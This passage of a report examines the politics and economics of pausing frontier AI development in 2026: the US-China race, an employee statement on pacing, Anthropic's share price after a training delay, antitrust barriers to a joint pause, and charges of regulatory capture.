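This argument depends on all the leading American developers slowing down. If Anthropic pauses alone, Chinese developers can still distil models from OpenAI and Google. The one-year estimate is also a judgement. If Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American help, a six-month lead would last only six months.

AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet keep a foreign state from stealing their models, so China might get any new capability soon after the companies do. Slowing down while improving security could therefore lengthen the American lead. If China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. In the group's example, which uses assumed numbers, regulation reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead.

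Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the concrete rules safety advocates want would change the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. That estimate doesn't cover a pause by the United States alone, and the post notes that most people who discuss a pause want one that includes China.

### Pressure from employees

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 people from nearly a dozen companies signed it, including Amodei, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

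The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate pause. One of them, Dean Ball, says in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who also signed, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, though he calls his numbers very approximate. The request was modest enough for people with quite different views of the danger to sign. It also required little of their employers, since a chief executive who signs a request to the government doesn't commit the company to anything.

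Critics quickly objected that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that the industry could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The usual answer is that a developer that stops alone only falls behind. But the researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the danger is now high enough for a developer to stop alone, and that doing so would make it easier for others to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, too, a leading firm gains by slowing down alone if the hazard is high enough.

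Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He demanded a pause and reminded them of their companies' earlier promises to stop if AI became too dangerous. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which the company had already replaced in February.

Some employees go further and resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to UA.News. A developer can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a whole team, so group resignations are a bigger threat. Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to stay quiet, because a long pause could lower the shares' value.

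There is little evidence that either the statement or Coxon's resignation made any developer slow down. The August pauses came within weeks of the statement, but the companies' own incidents are enough to explain them.

### Investors and a supplier

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, which gave it money that could help it survive a delay and shareholders who might oppose one. Those shareholders could first react 11 days later, when *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the postponed training run about 20 minutes before US trading opened. The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day and closed at $106.45.

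The rise in Anthropic's shares when Amodei announced the delay doesn't mean investors liked it. The shares had fallen 26.5 per cent in the first four days after the flotation and were already recovering, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). They had risen 11 per cent on the trading day before the announcement. Other technology shares also rose on the day of the announcement. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45 per cent, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was up by about 6 per cent during the day, according to the headline of Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026).

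Anthropic also had good news of its own. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, attributes the early rise to rumours of strong revenue in November and an analyst's estimate that revenue had grown about 10 per cent in a month. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* adds that funds tracking MSCI's share indexes would soon have to buy the stock, and it lists the delay as bad news.

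Such large price movements could easily hide the effect of a short delay. If Anthropic received all its future profits six weeks late and investors discounted them at 10 per cent a year, the company would be worth about 1.1 per cent less. That is about $1 a share, while the price rose by $14.57. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a rival in the meantime. An announcement that Anthropic was extending the delay in January would be a better test, particularly if it came on a day with no other news and rivals' shares barely moved.

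Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use for training, so it has more reason to oppose a general slowdown, which might reduce chip sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting limits on chip exports to China, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. But that argument was about where Nvidia could sell chips, not how fast developers should train models.

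A delay by one developer needn't hurt Nvidia, since another may buy the chips. Even a national slowdown might not reduce sales much at first. One AI Futures Project proposal would have developers use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. At most 5 per cent would be left for making models more capable, but all the chips would still be in use.

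### Why a joint pause may be illegal

US competition law makes it much riskier for developers to agree to slow down than to slow down separately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a promise by rivals to stop developing and releasing models could fall into that category. The risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

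| Arrangement | Legal risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | Rivals may not follow |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Uncertain | One developer's failed test still holds back the others |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause together | High | A court may condemn it without considering safety |
| A law requires all of them to pause | Low | Congress has to pass it |

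To make a joint pause believable, developers need clear commitments, a way to check on one another and penalties for cheating. These would also make the pause easier to attack in court, because they would be evidence of an illegal agreement.

A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is so great and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits by states even if federal regulators did nothing.

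On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development and might have harmed paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.) A lawsuit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, and Google in particular kept releasing models. But even a weak case could make executives more reluctant to discuss a pause with one another.

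### What the companies asked for

OpenAI asked members of Congress how far competition law would allow an industry-wide slowdown, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l'IA è legale*. It has also said it needs no exemption for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These positions are compatible because sharing information about a dangerous fault is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay products. The talks seem to have been about safety, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

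Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As described, it wouldn't protect an agreement to slow down. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

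A statute could avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including tests that models must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Like Amodei's earlier proposal, these rules would still let developers race to train unreleased models.

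The government might also be able to act under existing law. In Zvi's post, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect voluntary agreements from competition law if the government approves them. Developers could then set up a body to run independent tests and coordinate delays. This would probably be quicker than passing a new law, but it would bind only the companies that joined and need the support of an administration that has shown little interest in a slowdown.

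### Do the leading companies want to protect themselves?

Critics accuse the leading developers of *regulatory capture*, or shaping their industry's rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The accusation gained support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, according to UA.News.

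Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption from competition law and compared them to "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. That makes capture harder, but the leaked bill suggests that some of the work toward it still happens in private.

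Whether rules protect the leading developers depends on what the rules require. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $81 billion, but 20 per cent at one with $100 million. A limit on capability would instead help smaller developers, because the leaders would have to wait at the limit while others caught up. The charge that leaders support rules out of self-interest is therefore more convincing for expensive licensing than for a cap on the most advanced models. Self-interest is also a good reason to be wary of a broad exemption from competition law, since companies could use private talks about delaying dangerous models to delay ordinary products or keep prices high.
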